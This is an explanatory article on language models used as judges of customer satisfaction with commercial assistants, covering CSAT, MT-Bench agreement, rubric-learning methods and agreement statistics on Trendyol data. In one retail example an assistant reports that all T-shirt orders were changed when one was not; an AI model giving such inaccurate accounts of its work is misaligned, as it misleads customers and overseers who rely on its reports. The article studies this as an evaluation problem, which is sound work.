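# Language models as judges of user satisfaction with specialised commercial assistants

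## What a satisfaction judge is and what it stands in for

A satisfaction judge is a language model that a company uses to decide, from the text of a conversation, whether a customer was happy with an automated assistant's help. Suppose a shopper on a clothing site asks whether a rain jacket can go in the washing machine. The assistant looks up the care sheet and replies that it can, at 30 degrees and without fabric softener. The shopper types "great, thanks" and leaves. That night a second model receives the transcript and grading instructions and returns the word "satisfied", without anyone having asked the shopper. If it returns the same word for 8,300 of the day's 10,000 conversations, the company's dashboard shows a satisfaction rate of 83%.

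A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training, it can answer questions and follow written instructions. The assistant is the AI system whose answers the company wants to evaluate. The judge is a language model that the company prompts to evaluate those answers, and the rubric is the set of written criteria in the judge's prompt. The assistant and the judge can run on the same underlying model with different instructions.

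A shop's stock, prices and return rules change weekly, and most of them never appeared in any model's training text. Many commercial assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), answering from documents they look up. The company splits its documents into short passages and indexes them. When a customer asks a question, the system searches the index, sometimes after rewording the question, and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. eBay's support assistant works this way, as Fuchs, Ekimov and colleagues describe in *Optimizing Retrieval-Augmented Generation for E-Commerce How-To Assistance*. Each step can fail. For example, the search may return the care sheet for a different jacket, or last year's care sheet for the right jacket, and the answer will read just as smoothly. A judge that sees only the conversation can't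 check the answer against the correct care sheet.

Some assistants also take actions that have effects outside the conversation. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants at Nubank, a digital bank, that use software tools to carry out operations such as reissuing a card. The evidence available to the judge then depends on whether the company gives it the log of those operations or only the chat.

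### How companies measured satisfaction before

The customer satisfaction score, CSAT, comes from a survey. Finn and Downie, in *What is CSAT and how to calculate it?*, give the usual question, "How satisfied were you with your experience?", and the usual arithmetic for a five-point scale:

CSAT = 100 × (number of ratings of 4 or 5) ÷ (number of ratings received)

If 200 customers reply and 150 of them choose 4 or 5, CSAT is 75%. This figure excludes customers who ignored the survey, and Finn and Downie note that people are more likely to reply after an unusually good or bad experience. Some companies use a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 10 instead. A thumbs-up button is a one-click version of the survey, but it usually rates a single answer, while a survey covers the whole conversation.

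Support teams track other metrics besides CSAT. Nubank relies on a transactional net promoter score, which it gets by asking customers right after a support conversation how likely they are to recommend the company. It also reports a self-service rate, the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without a human employee. Unlike the promoter score, this rate doesn't depend on customers' opinions. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can usually raise one metric by letting the other fall. For example, if the assistant passes hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff, this raises the promoter score and lowers the self-service rate.

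### Why companies turned to judges

Few customers leave ratings. Fin, the support-software company formerly called Intercom, reports in *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* that 8% of its clients' conversations have a survey score. Fin argues that a model can judge every conversation, where a manager could only sample, because support, unlike a restaurant meal, leaves a complete transcript. Its product scores each conversation from 1 to 5 and reports the percentage that score 4 or 5, as CSAT does. Cisco's *Overview of Auto CSAT* describes a similar product, which uses models to predict a CSAT score for each customer contact from transcripts, operational data and past surveys. Both companies have a commercial interest in recommending these products.

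Speed matters at least as much. The standard way to compare two versions of an assistant is an A/B test, which gives some users the old version and others the new one. Because so few users rate anything, ratings accumulate slowly, and a version that nobody has used yet has none. Nubank's developers therefore have judges score each candidate version on real or simulated conversations first, and they run A/B tests only on candidates that hold steady or improve. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) describe a common form of this check in which a language model also plays the customer, at a few cents per transcript. They argue that a controlled study with people for every candidate would be far too slow when a team keeps changing the model, the prompt and the tools.

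A simulated customer has no satisfaction for the judge to detect, so the verdict can only mean that a real person in that position would have been satisfied, or that the assistant met the rubric's criteria.

Specialists are the other bottleneck. A company that runs a legal or medical assistant would like lawyers or doctors to read its answers, but their time is scarce and expensive. OpenSearch, a search-software project, describes the same problem in evaluating search results, where people who know both the subject and the users' goals are invaluable, but there are never enough of them to handle large volumes.

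### Four things "satisfied" can mean

A judge's label may stand in for the user's own rating, a lay rater's impression, a specialist's verdict on quality, or task success, and companies tend to use one word for all four.

The user rating is the score reported by the person who had the conversation. Only that person knows what they wanted and how much patience they had left. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026), a study of support conversations at an online fundraising platform, opens with a customer whose refund was stuck. The customer stayed polite and thanked the agent at the end, then rated the exchange 1 out of 5 because it was "too convoluted". Someone reading only the messages would have had little reason to guess such a low rating.

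A lay rater is someone without professional knowledge of the domain who reads the conversation afterwards and scores it. Bodhwani and colleagues hired three lay raters and told them to rate the feeling of being served and ignore the mechanics. Lay raters can score any conversation a company picks, including the great majority that users never rate. But they are reacting to a text, and they had nothing at stake in the conversation, such as a refund.

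A specialist can tell whether the answer was right. A pharmacist will notice a wrong dose in a reply that the patient found clear and kind. A specialist may also rate a reply higher than the user does. When a bank's assistant correctly refuses to raise a credit limit and explains the rule well, a banking specialist may give it full marks while the customer leaves furious.

When a task changes a record, as a refund does, someone can check the record to see whether the task succeeded, without relying on anyone's opinion. Many conversations leave no such record. If a shopper asks which of two jackets is warmer, for example, no order changes, and the nearest substitute is a specialist's view of whether the answer was correct.

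One retail conversation from Bodhwani and colleagues shows how much judge scores, human ratings and task success can differ. It comes from a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The customer asks how many T-shirt options the shop has, and asks the assistant to change all pending T-shirt orders to purple, size S, v-neck, polyester. The assistant verifies the customer's name and postcode, lists the options and reports that both changes went through. The customer ends the chat satisfied. The researchers scored the transcript with two judge prompts (their main judge model was Claude Opus 4.8), and both gave it 7 out of 7. The three lay raters gave it 5.5 on average. A check of the shop's database showed that one pending order had never changed, so the conversation scored zero on task success. Twelve of the assistant's thirteen operations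 were correct, and nothing in the conversation the customer saw revealed that the other was missing.

The judge's prompt partly determines which of these targets is measured. In that study, one of the two prompts has the judge act as an operations supervisor who sees the assistant's operations as well as the chat and puts company policy and task resolution first, so a polite assistant that skipped the identity check must score low. The other has the judge act as an ordinary shopper, who sees only what the shopper could have seen and rates how the conversation felt. A company could label either score "satisfaction" on a dashboard. Good wording has limits, though. In the T-shirt case, the judge missed the unchanged order even though the supervisor prompt told it to consider resolution.

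Commercial scores often mix customers' feelings with the quality of the answer. In *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score*, Fin tells buyers that the score "measures how customers feel about their support experience". Its signals include strong emotion and customer effort, which bear on feelings, but also whether the answer was clear and accurate, which a customer often cannot tell. When Fin introduced the score, it tested it on 2,000 conversations that its most experienced support agents had graded by hand, and reported an F-score of 0.8 (a measure that drops when the judge misses cases or raises false alarms). This is evidence that the score agrees with support specialists, but a buyer who wants to know how customers would have answered a survey needs a comparison with customers' ratings.

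### The 2023 experiment behind the method

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and its best-known figure. The paper reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. Six models answered all the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the better one or a tie. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the researchers gave it each pair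 in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 and the human voters picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and pairs where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the replies changed, which leaves 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. When the excluded comparisons are included and "tie" is allowed as a third verdict, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between two humans. Random guessing would give 50% agreement with two verdicts and 33% with three. GPT-4 also matched 87% of the non-tied votes and 64% of all votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the reply they prefer.

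This was a strong result for ranking general-purpose chatbots, but a satisfaction rate depends on whether each answer is good enough on its own, which the experiment did not measure. A judge that scored every answer two points too high would still pick the same winner from any pair, yet more answers would clear the pass mark and the satisfaction rate would rise. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade answers one at a time, and agreement was again 85%. However, they converted the grades into winners and losers before comparing them with the human votes, so this did not test a pass mark either.

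Agreement also varied widely around the average, from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. A company that wants to know whether this month's assistant satisfies more customers than last month's is usually comparing two versions that are close in quality, where agreement was about 70%.

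The subject matter was also general. Voting on a blog post about Hawaii doesn't require a shop's returns policy or a patient's chart. Zheng and colleagues counted their graduate students as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. That is fair for general questions, but most of the students would be lay raters on a drug interaction or an indemnity clause. Judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4 (Potteiger used GPT-5.4), so a rerun today might well show higher agreement, but still only about which of two general answers people prefer.

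The same study gives early evidence that a judge makes more mistakes when it isn't given the right answer. In a small test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It made this mistake even on basic problems that it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution in the judge's prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The judge cannot work out a reference for a question about one bank's fee rules, so someone at the bank has to supply it.

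## How a judge decides that an answer is satisfactory

Someone at the company makes most of the choices that determine a judge's verdict before the judge reads any conversation. They choose the text it will read, the role, criteria and examples in its prompt, the scale it will answer on, and the scores that will count as "satisfied". Software then inserts each conversation into the prompt, collects the scores and counts them. A change at any of these steps can change the satisfaction rate even if the assistant stays the same.

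Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran the broadest test of such choices, with ten judge models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was, and checked answers to difficult exam questions. They did not rate user satisfaction, so the figures indicate how much a design choice can change a judge's verdicts but can't be applied to a shop's satisfaction scores.

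### The evidence

The text a judge reads may include the user's reaction to the answer, which helps indicate whether the user was satisfied. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) describes programmers who point out an error in their next message when an answer has failed, and say thanks when it has worked. The researchers had a DeepSeek reasoning model score answers from 1 to 5, and their own manual review agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. However, the reviewers were reading transcripts, and the programmers themselves might have scored the answers differently.

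Users often don't react to the final answer in a conversation, and an answer that a company is testing before release has no user reaction either. The judge then has to predict satisfaction from the request and the answer alone, which is harder.

A judge needs a reference to check facts against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff put the correct answer in the prompt next to the assistant's answer, and their judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers took the judges' own verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed. For a shop, the reference would be the current returns policy and the log of what the assistant did to the order. In medicine or law, it might be notes that specialists write for the judge model.

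### The role

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after buying a kettle, and the assistant grants it even though the shop's limit is 30 days. A judge instructed to predict how the customer felt should give the conversation a high score, while one instructed to check correctness and policy should fail it. Both verdicts would be correct under their instructions. The supervisor and shopper prompts of Bodhwani and colleagues differ in this way, and a company has to decide which kind of verdict it wants before it can assess a judge.

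Assessing response quality first can make a language model worse at predicting user satisfaction. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict whether users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. When they asked GPT-4 only to score satisfaction, it reached an F-score of 68.3 out of 100. When they had it assess a hand-picked list of response-quality features first, the score fell to 57.7.

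### The rubric, and how SPUR learns one

A rubric can be one line or several pages. In the exam-question task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts, with explicit principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples, barely changed how often judges were right. However, the share of errors in which a judge passed a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching to a different judge model changed that share by up to 56.1 points.

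Two equally accurate judges can produce different satisfaction rates if one mostly errs by passing bad answers and the other by failing good ones. For example, two judges might each make 20 mistakes on the same 600 answers, which makes both 96.7% accurate. If the first wrongly passes 15 answers and wrongly fails 5, its count of good answers is 10 too high. If the second wrongly passes 5 and wrongly fails 15, its count is 10 too low. Their satisfaction rates then differ by 3.3 percentage points.

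*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions made judges' scores vary less when the researchers reworded the prompt, but did little to help judges tell better texts from worse ones.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the criteria for a rubric from conversations that users had already rated. Their method, Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), has three stages.

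1. GPT-4 reads one rated conversation at a time. If the user clicked "like", the prompt asks how the user expressed satisfaction, and allows at most three reasons, all grounded in the text. If the user clicked "dislike", it asks the same about dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses the reasons into a rubric. There are too many for one prompt, so it takes them 100 at a time, writes a ten-item rubric, and revises those items when the next batch comes in. This produces ten signs of satisfaction and, separately, ten signs of dissatisfaction.
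3. GPT-4 applies both lists to a new conversation. It answers yes or no to each item, and gives each "yes" a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly that behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. A "no" scores 0.

The result is a single number between −100 and 100:

SPUR score = (sum of the ten satisfaction items) − (sum of the ten dissatisfaction items)

The rubric for Bing Copilot counts thanking the assistant and asking curious follow-up questions as signs of satisfaction, and repeating a request or receiving an overly technical answer as signs of dissatisfaction. If a user has to repeat a question (7 points), then says thanks (8) and asks a follow-up (5), the score is 8 + 5 − 7 = 6. The prompt limits GPT-4 to judging the user's own words, with the assistant's replies only as context.

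After learning from about 400 rated Copilot conversations, SPUR reached an F-score of 75.4 against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, compared with 68.3 for GPT-4 without a learned rubric. Lin and colleagues also tested SPUR on three public collections of conversations about bookings, services and films, where annotators supplied the labels. SPUR gained 9.3 points on the film conversations and 5.4 on one set of booking conversations, but only 0.7 on the third collection.

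The rubrics worked less well on collections other than the one they were learned from. On the three other collections, replacing the Copilot rubric with one learned from each collection raised F-scores by 13% on average. The booking rubric included items such as failed bookings and false confirmations, which the general assistant's rubric lacked. A bank that uses a retailer's rubric should expect a similar drop in F-score.

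SPUR's main weakness is that it depends on the user's words. Potteiger's refund customer stayed polite, said thanks and then rated the exchange 1 out of 5. SPUR would probably have awarded points for gratitude and for the lack of frustration. A "false confirmation" item also can't detect the error if the customer leaves before discovering it, as happened with the T-shirt order that was left unchanged.

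SPUR also suits whole conversations better than single messages. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used SPUR to sort individual user messages from the same three public collections into satisfied, neutral and dissatisfied, and got F-scores between 32 and 42. The paper's own method, PRAISE, scored between 57 and 64. In PRAISE, a language model writes the criteria and some sample sentences for each. A small statistical model then classifies new messages by how closely they resemble the samples, so the company doesn't have to pay to run a large model on every message.

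### Examples in the prompt

Many prompts include a few conversations with the correct label attached, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In Lin and colleagues' test, two examples lowered GPT-4's F-score on Copilot from 68.3 to 61.9, and GPT-4 also did worse on the other three collections. The researchers argue that a couple of examples can't cover the many ways people show satisfaction, so they bias the verdict. But Kim and colleagues found that three examples raised the F-score of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo on all three collections they tested.

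In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared scores from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with users' own ratings of answers from planning assistants. Adding examples hardly changed the correlation (0.19 either way), but the judge became noticeably better at catching answers that had left users dissatisfied. The examples may have made it more willing to give low scores without making it much better at ranking answers. If so, they will shift the measured satisfaction rate, and a company should not directly compare rates obtained with different examples.

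### The output scale

The judge may return a word, a score from 1 to 5, or a number out of 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every scale to a range of 1 to 7 and found that changing the scale alone could shift the gap between the judge's average and the human average by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 did badly for toxicity, probably because judges took zero to mean "neutral" when it was only the midpoint. Finer scales (0 to 1 in decimals, and 0 to 100) came slightly closer to the lay raters' scores than the coarser scales did.

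*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its human raters and judge models scored 150 items from six general benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and agreement was highest on 0–5. The item-response study found modest gains from a 5-point scale and no consistent further gain from 7 points. The studies used different tasks and measures of agreement, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they give no reason to think one scale is universally best. For a company that tracks a rate over time, keeping the same scale probably matters more than finding the best one.

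### The cut-off

To turn a judge's scores into labels, someone must choose the lowest score that counts as "satisfied", and the satisfaction rate depends on that choice. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to 40% of cases, a 4 to 30%, a 3 to 15%, and a 2 or 1 to the rest. The same scores produce a satisfaction rate of 40% if only a 5 counts as satisfied, 70% if a 4 also counts, and 85% if a 3 does too.

Under the usual CSAT convention, an answer is satisfactory if it scores at least 4. Wang and colleagues use the same threshold, and their users chose 3 for an answer that gave some inspiration but too little detail. Kim and colleagues treat scores above 3 as satisfied, exactly 3 as neutral and below 3 as dissatisfied. In the example, that gives 70% satisfied, 15% neutral and 15% dissatisfied. A company that excluded the neutral cases would report 82% satisfied (70 ÷ 85).

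The cut-off also determines which quirks in the judge's scoring affect the satisfaction rate. If a reworded rubric turns a third of the 3s into 4s, the rate could rise from 70% to 75% for a company that counts scores of 4 and above as satisfactory, but it wouldn't change for a company with a cut-off of 3 or 5.

### One answer or two

The judge described so far scores one answer at a time. A judge can also pick the better of two answers, as GPT-4 did in most of the MT-Bench comparisons. Picking the better answer helps a company choose between two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't produce a satisfaction rate.

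Judges also seem easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave lower-quality answers superficial features that judges tend to favour. This flipped about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons, but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores.

One problem is that a forced choice produces a winner even when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored two sets of answers separately. The average gap was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant. When forced to choose, the same models picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again.

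### LLM-Rubric: nine questions and a prediction for each rater

A judge that is asked a single question about satisfaction has to weigh correctness, length, tone and much else at once, and to do so as a particular person would. In *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), the judge instead answers several narrower questions, and a small neural network learns from human ratings how to combine the answers.

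The conversations were about IT help with Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and the judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, now an old model. It answered nine questions about each conversation, each in a separate prompt. One was how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. The others covered naturalness, conciseness, redundancy, efficiency and several aspects of how the assistant cited its sources.

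For each question the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer, and not merely the answer it ranked highest. A judge that gives 5% to a rating of 1, 15% to 2, 50% to 3 and 30% to 4 has told them more than a judge that just returns "3". All these probabilities go into the network. Each of its weights is the sum of a part shared by all raters and an adjustment for one rater, so it can learn that one person rarely gives a 4 and another can't stand long answers. What comes out is a new set of probabilities for the rating that this particular rater would give, and their average is the prediction:

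predicted rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4)

The network is trained in two passes, first to predict the raters' answers to all nine questions and then with a focus on satisfaction. For training, 24 professional annotators produced 741 sets of ratings of 250 conversations with simulated users. For the main test, 13 of these annotators talked to the assistants themselves and rated their own conversations, 223 in all. The test labels are therefore user ratings, though the users were paid annotators rather than real customers.

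On those real conversations, the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 0.422 points on the 1-to-4 scale. Without the network, the judge's own answer to the satisfaction question had an error of 0.901, which was worse than the 0.82 from guessing the average rating every time. Adjusting only that answer reduced the error to 0.784, so most of the improvement depended on the other eight questions. Without the adjustments for individual raters, the error rose from 0.422 to 0.601.

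The error and correlation that Hashemi and colleagues report are hard to reconcile. On the conversations with simulated users, the error was 0.396, roughly half that of guessing the same rating every time. If both measures cover all the ratings together, predictions that close should correlate with the ratings at nearly 0.9, but the reported correlation was 0.40, and 0.35 on the real conversations. A company that adopts the method should check on its own data whether the method can tell good conversations from bad ones, and should not count on it to halve the error of a constant guess.

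The most promising result came from giving the network a rater's own answers to the eight narrower questions, which doubled the correlation with that rater's satisfaction to 0.72 on the real conversations. The questions evidently capture much of what satisfaction consisted of here, but gpt-3.5-turbo was bad at answering them, so a stronger judge might do better.

### Giving the judge a user's past ratings

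LLM-Rubric learns each rater's habits as parameters in a neural network, while Wang and colleagues describe them in the judge's prompt. Their benchmark, PersTurnBench (May 2026), concerns single answers rather than whole conversations. Chinese-speaking participants, many of them students, planned meals, gifts, trips or courses of study with an assistant and then rated every answer from 1 to 5.

Before judging a user's conversations in one area, such as travel, the system reads the conversations that user rated in the other three. It groups the answers by score and compares neighbouring groups to find what separated the user's 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. It records these differences in a short profile, along with the user's average rating and preferred format. The judge then works through a checklist. It decides whether the new answer meets this user's standard for a 4 and,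 if so, whether it also meets the standard for a 5. If the answer falls short of a 4, the judge gives it a 1, 2 or 3 depending on how serious its defects are.

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.36 across 6,474 answers and 90 users. The best judge without personal information reached 0.21 with the same model. In a smaller test on 20 users, removing the profile lowered the correlation from 0.30 to 0.14 and left the judge almost unable to identify dissatisfied users. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini and adding the adjustment described below raised the correlation to 0.42, which is still modest.

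Much of the gain comes from knowing how generously a person rates. Wang and colleagues also tried a method without a judge, which finds the most similar past answers and reuses the user's ratings of them. It reached 0.33, not far behind the judge, but was much worse at detecting dissatisfaction, so reading the new answer does help.

The main results include a final adjustment, which ranks the new answers a user receives by the judge's scores and then assigns final scores in the same proportions as that user's past ratings. If 85% of someone's past ratings were 4 or 5, about 85% of the new answers will count as satisfactory, however good or bad the assistant has become. The adjustment helps to rank answers, but a company can't use it to track its satisfaction rate. When Wang and colleagues compared seven candidate assistants, they instead converted each score by reference to the judge's scores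 for earlier answers, so that a better assistant could score higher. The share of answers judged satisfactory then ranged from 86.3% to 98.7%.

Personalised judging also needs past ratings, and most customers of a shop or a bank have never left one.

### Scoring only what the user asked for

When a language model plays the user, the evaluator has a list of the user's preferences, written in advance, which no company has for its real customers. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) chose not to mark the assistant against the whole list, reasoning that it can't be blamed for ignoring a preference the user never mentioned.

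The benchmark has 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. The simulated user follows a card that the assistant never sees. The card describes a personality and a few needs, such as wanting a brief recommendation or wanting to know the reason for each question. Afterwards a judge, usually GPT-6 Luna, gives each need a status.

| Status of the need | Credit |
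|---|---|
| Satisfied | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0.5 |
| Not satisfied | 0 |
| The user never expressed it | not scored |
| The user expressed it, but the assistant had no further turn | not scored |
| The assistant replied, but the evidence is too thin to judge | not scored |
| The need doesn't apply to this task | not scored |

The score for a conversation is the average credit of the scored needs, times 100. For example, a card lists five needs. The user never mentions one and raises another in the closing message, so neither is scored. The assistant fully meets one of the remaining three, half meets the next and ignores the last. The score is 100 × (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50, whereas counting all five needs would have given 30.

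In the shared prompt, the judge is told to quote both the user's request and the assistant's response, not to treat praise from the user as proof of satisfaction, and to withhold credit if the assistant pleased the user by breaking a policy or getting a fact wrong. SPUR would instead count the same praise in the assistant's favour.

Deng and colleagues score the task separately from the user's needs, and the two scores can differ widely. One customer-service persona was a self-doubting customer who wanted the assistant to verify a detail against the account or order record. Averaged over 20 assistants, conversations with this customer had the highest task score of any persona in that domain, 78.7, and the lowest needs score, 37.1. The assistants usually completed the request but often did not resolve the customer's doubt.

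The rule leaves one customer-service persona out of the comparison of needs, because that persona gives up early and has no scored needs. This is a drawback, since real customers who leave before explaining what they want may well be some of the least satisfied. Deng and colleagues also caution that their scores measure whether an assistant met written criteria, and that only studies with people could show how those scores relate to users' experiences.

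## How agreement between a judge and people is calculated

To check whether it can rely on a judge, a company needs a set of cases that both the judge and people have labelled. Comparing the labels takes simple arithmetic, but agreement can look good or poor depending on the statistic the company chooses. *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026) compares four judges with shoppers' own ratings at Trendyol, Türkiye's largest e-commerce platform, and includes enough figures to calculate most of the usual statistics.

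### The Trendyol study

Many questions that shoppers ask on Trendyol resemble ones that sellers have already answered. The assistant looks up similar past questions and their answers, and a language model uses them to write a short reply. The shopper can give the reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, the shopper may also pick a reason: the reply was irrelevant, incomplete, unclear or misleading.

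Türkmen and Keleş took about 150,000 replies that shoppers had rated. They asked each judge to label each reply satisfied or dissatisfied and, if dissatisfied, to choose one of the same four reasons. Besides the question and the reply, the judge's prompt contained material the shopper had not seen, namely the past questions and answers that the search had found and the assistant's instructions.

The prompt also contained ten examples. The researchers had already tuned the prompt by trying several sets of examples on a separate sample and keeping the set that gave the best agreement.

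The prompt's criteria differed somewhat from a shopper's. The judge had to check that the reply used only the retrieved material. If the search had found nothing useful, the correct reply was "I am sorry, I do not know". A shopper who asks whether a drill comes with a battery has little reason to give that reply a thumbs-up, so the instructions probably caused some of the disagreement.

The ratings come only from shoppers who chose to leave one, and 77.2% of those shoppers were satisfied. Nobody knows how the other shoppers felt, or whether the judges would have agreed with them equally well.

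### Agreement rate

The agreement rate is the number of cases in which the judge and the person gave the same label, divided by the total number of cases.

| Judge | Satisfaction rate according to the judge | Agreement rate with users | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 0.15 |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 72.5% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 73.5% | 0.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.27 |

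The published margins of error imply that the two OpenAI models judged roughly all 150,000 replies, while Gemini and Claude judged only about 10,000 each. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

o4-mini disagreed with users on 27.5% of the replies, even though its overall satisfaction rate of 76.3% was close to the users' 77.2%. Türkmen and Keleş don't report how those disagreements divide, but the split can be calculated from their figures. Because the users' rate is 0.9 percentage points higher, replies that satisfied only the user must outnumber those that satisfied only the judge by 0.9 points. The two groups add up to 27.5%, so they are 14.2% and 13.3% of all replies respectively. The shares that satisfied both or neither follow by subtraction.

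| | User satisfied | User dissatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini says satisfied | 63.0% | 13.3% | 76.3% |
| o4-mini says dissatisfied | 14.2% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Total | 77.2% | 22.8% | 100% |

This two-by-two table is derived from the published percentages; Türkmen and Keleş did not publish it.

Out of 1,000 replies, o4-mini failed 142 that the shopper liked and passed 133 that the shopper disliked. These errors nearly cancel, so the judge's overall satisfaction rate is almost the same as the shoppers'. A company that compared only those rates would miss all 275 errors. It would notice them if it used the judge to choose replies for staff to review, because shoppers disliked only 95 of the 237 replies that the judge flagged.

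The agreement rate can also be misleading, because most of the shoppers were satisfied. A judge that returned "satisfied" every time, without reading anything, would have agreed with 77.2% of them, a higher rate than any of the four models achieved.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate. The other term, pₑ, is the agreement rate to expect if the judge handed out its labels at random, in the same proportions as it actually used. For o4-mini, the judge and the user would both say "satisfied" by luck in 0.772 × 0.763 of cases, and both "dissatisfied" in 0.228 × 0.237. That gives a pₑ of 0.643, so

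κ = (0.725 − 0.643) ÷ (1 − 0.643) = 0.23

Chance alone would produce 64.3% agreement, and o4-mini's agreement was 8.2 percentage points higher, out of a possible 35.7. For the judge that always outputs "satisfied", pₒ and pₑ are both 0.772, so kappa is 0.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a common scale from 1977, on which values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". On this scale, GPT-4o and Gemini showed slight agreement with Trendyol's shoppers, while o4-mini and Claude showed fair agreement.

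Kappa also depends on the base rate, the true share of satisfied cases. Suppose Trendyol improved its assistant until 95% of shoppers were satisfied, and o4-mini still recognised satisfied and dissatisfied shoppers as accurately as before. Its agreement rate would rise from 72.5% to 79.7%, but its kappa would fall from 0.23 to 0.10. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of models that extract legal reasoning, reports this effect, known as the "kappa paradox". When nearly all cases have the same label, chance agreement is close to observed agreement, and small changes in either can change kappa greatly, even pushing it below zero.

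Trendyol's own data contains a milder case. On questions about sellers, GPT-4o's agreement rate was 2 points lower than on all questions, but its kappa was higher (0.19 against 0.15). Only 64.9% of shoppers were satisfied with the replies to those questions, so less agreement was expected by chance. Two companies with different satisfaction rates therefore can't rank their judges by kappa alone.

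A report that gives only the agreement rate usually makes a judge look better than one that gives kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with the human votes from MT-Bench. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Across all 21 judges, the agreement rate was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. Some of that gap probably comes from the handling of ties rather than from chance agreement, because the agreement rate leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa seems to include them.

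### Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy

Neither the agreement rate nor kappa shows which kind of mistake a judge makes. Sensitivity is the share of satisfied users whom the judge calls satisfied, and specificity is the share of dissatisfied users whom it calls dissatisfied. For o4-mini, from the derived table:

sensitivity = 63.0 ÷ 77.2 = 82%

specificity = 9.5 ÷ 22.8 = 42%

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 62%. Random guessing gives 50%. Always answering "satisfied" also gives 50%, because sensitivity is then 100% and specificity is 0%.

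The same derivation works for the other three judges, assuming the share of satisfied users was also 77.2% in the smaller samples that Gemini and Claude judged.

| Judge (derived figures) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 34% | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 85% | 42% | 63% |

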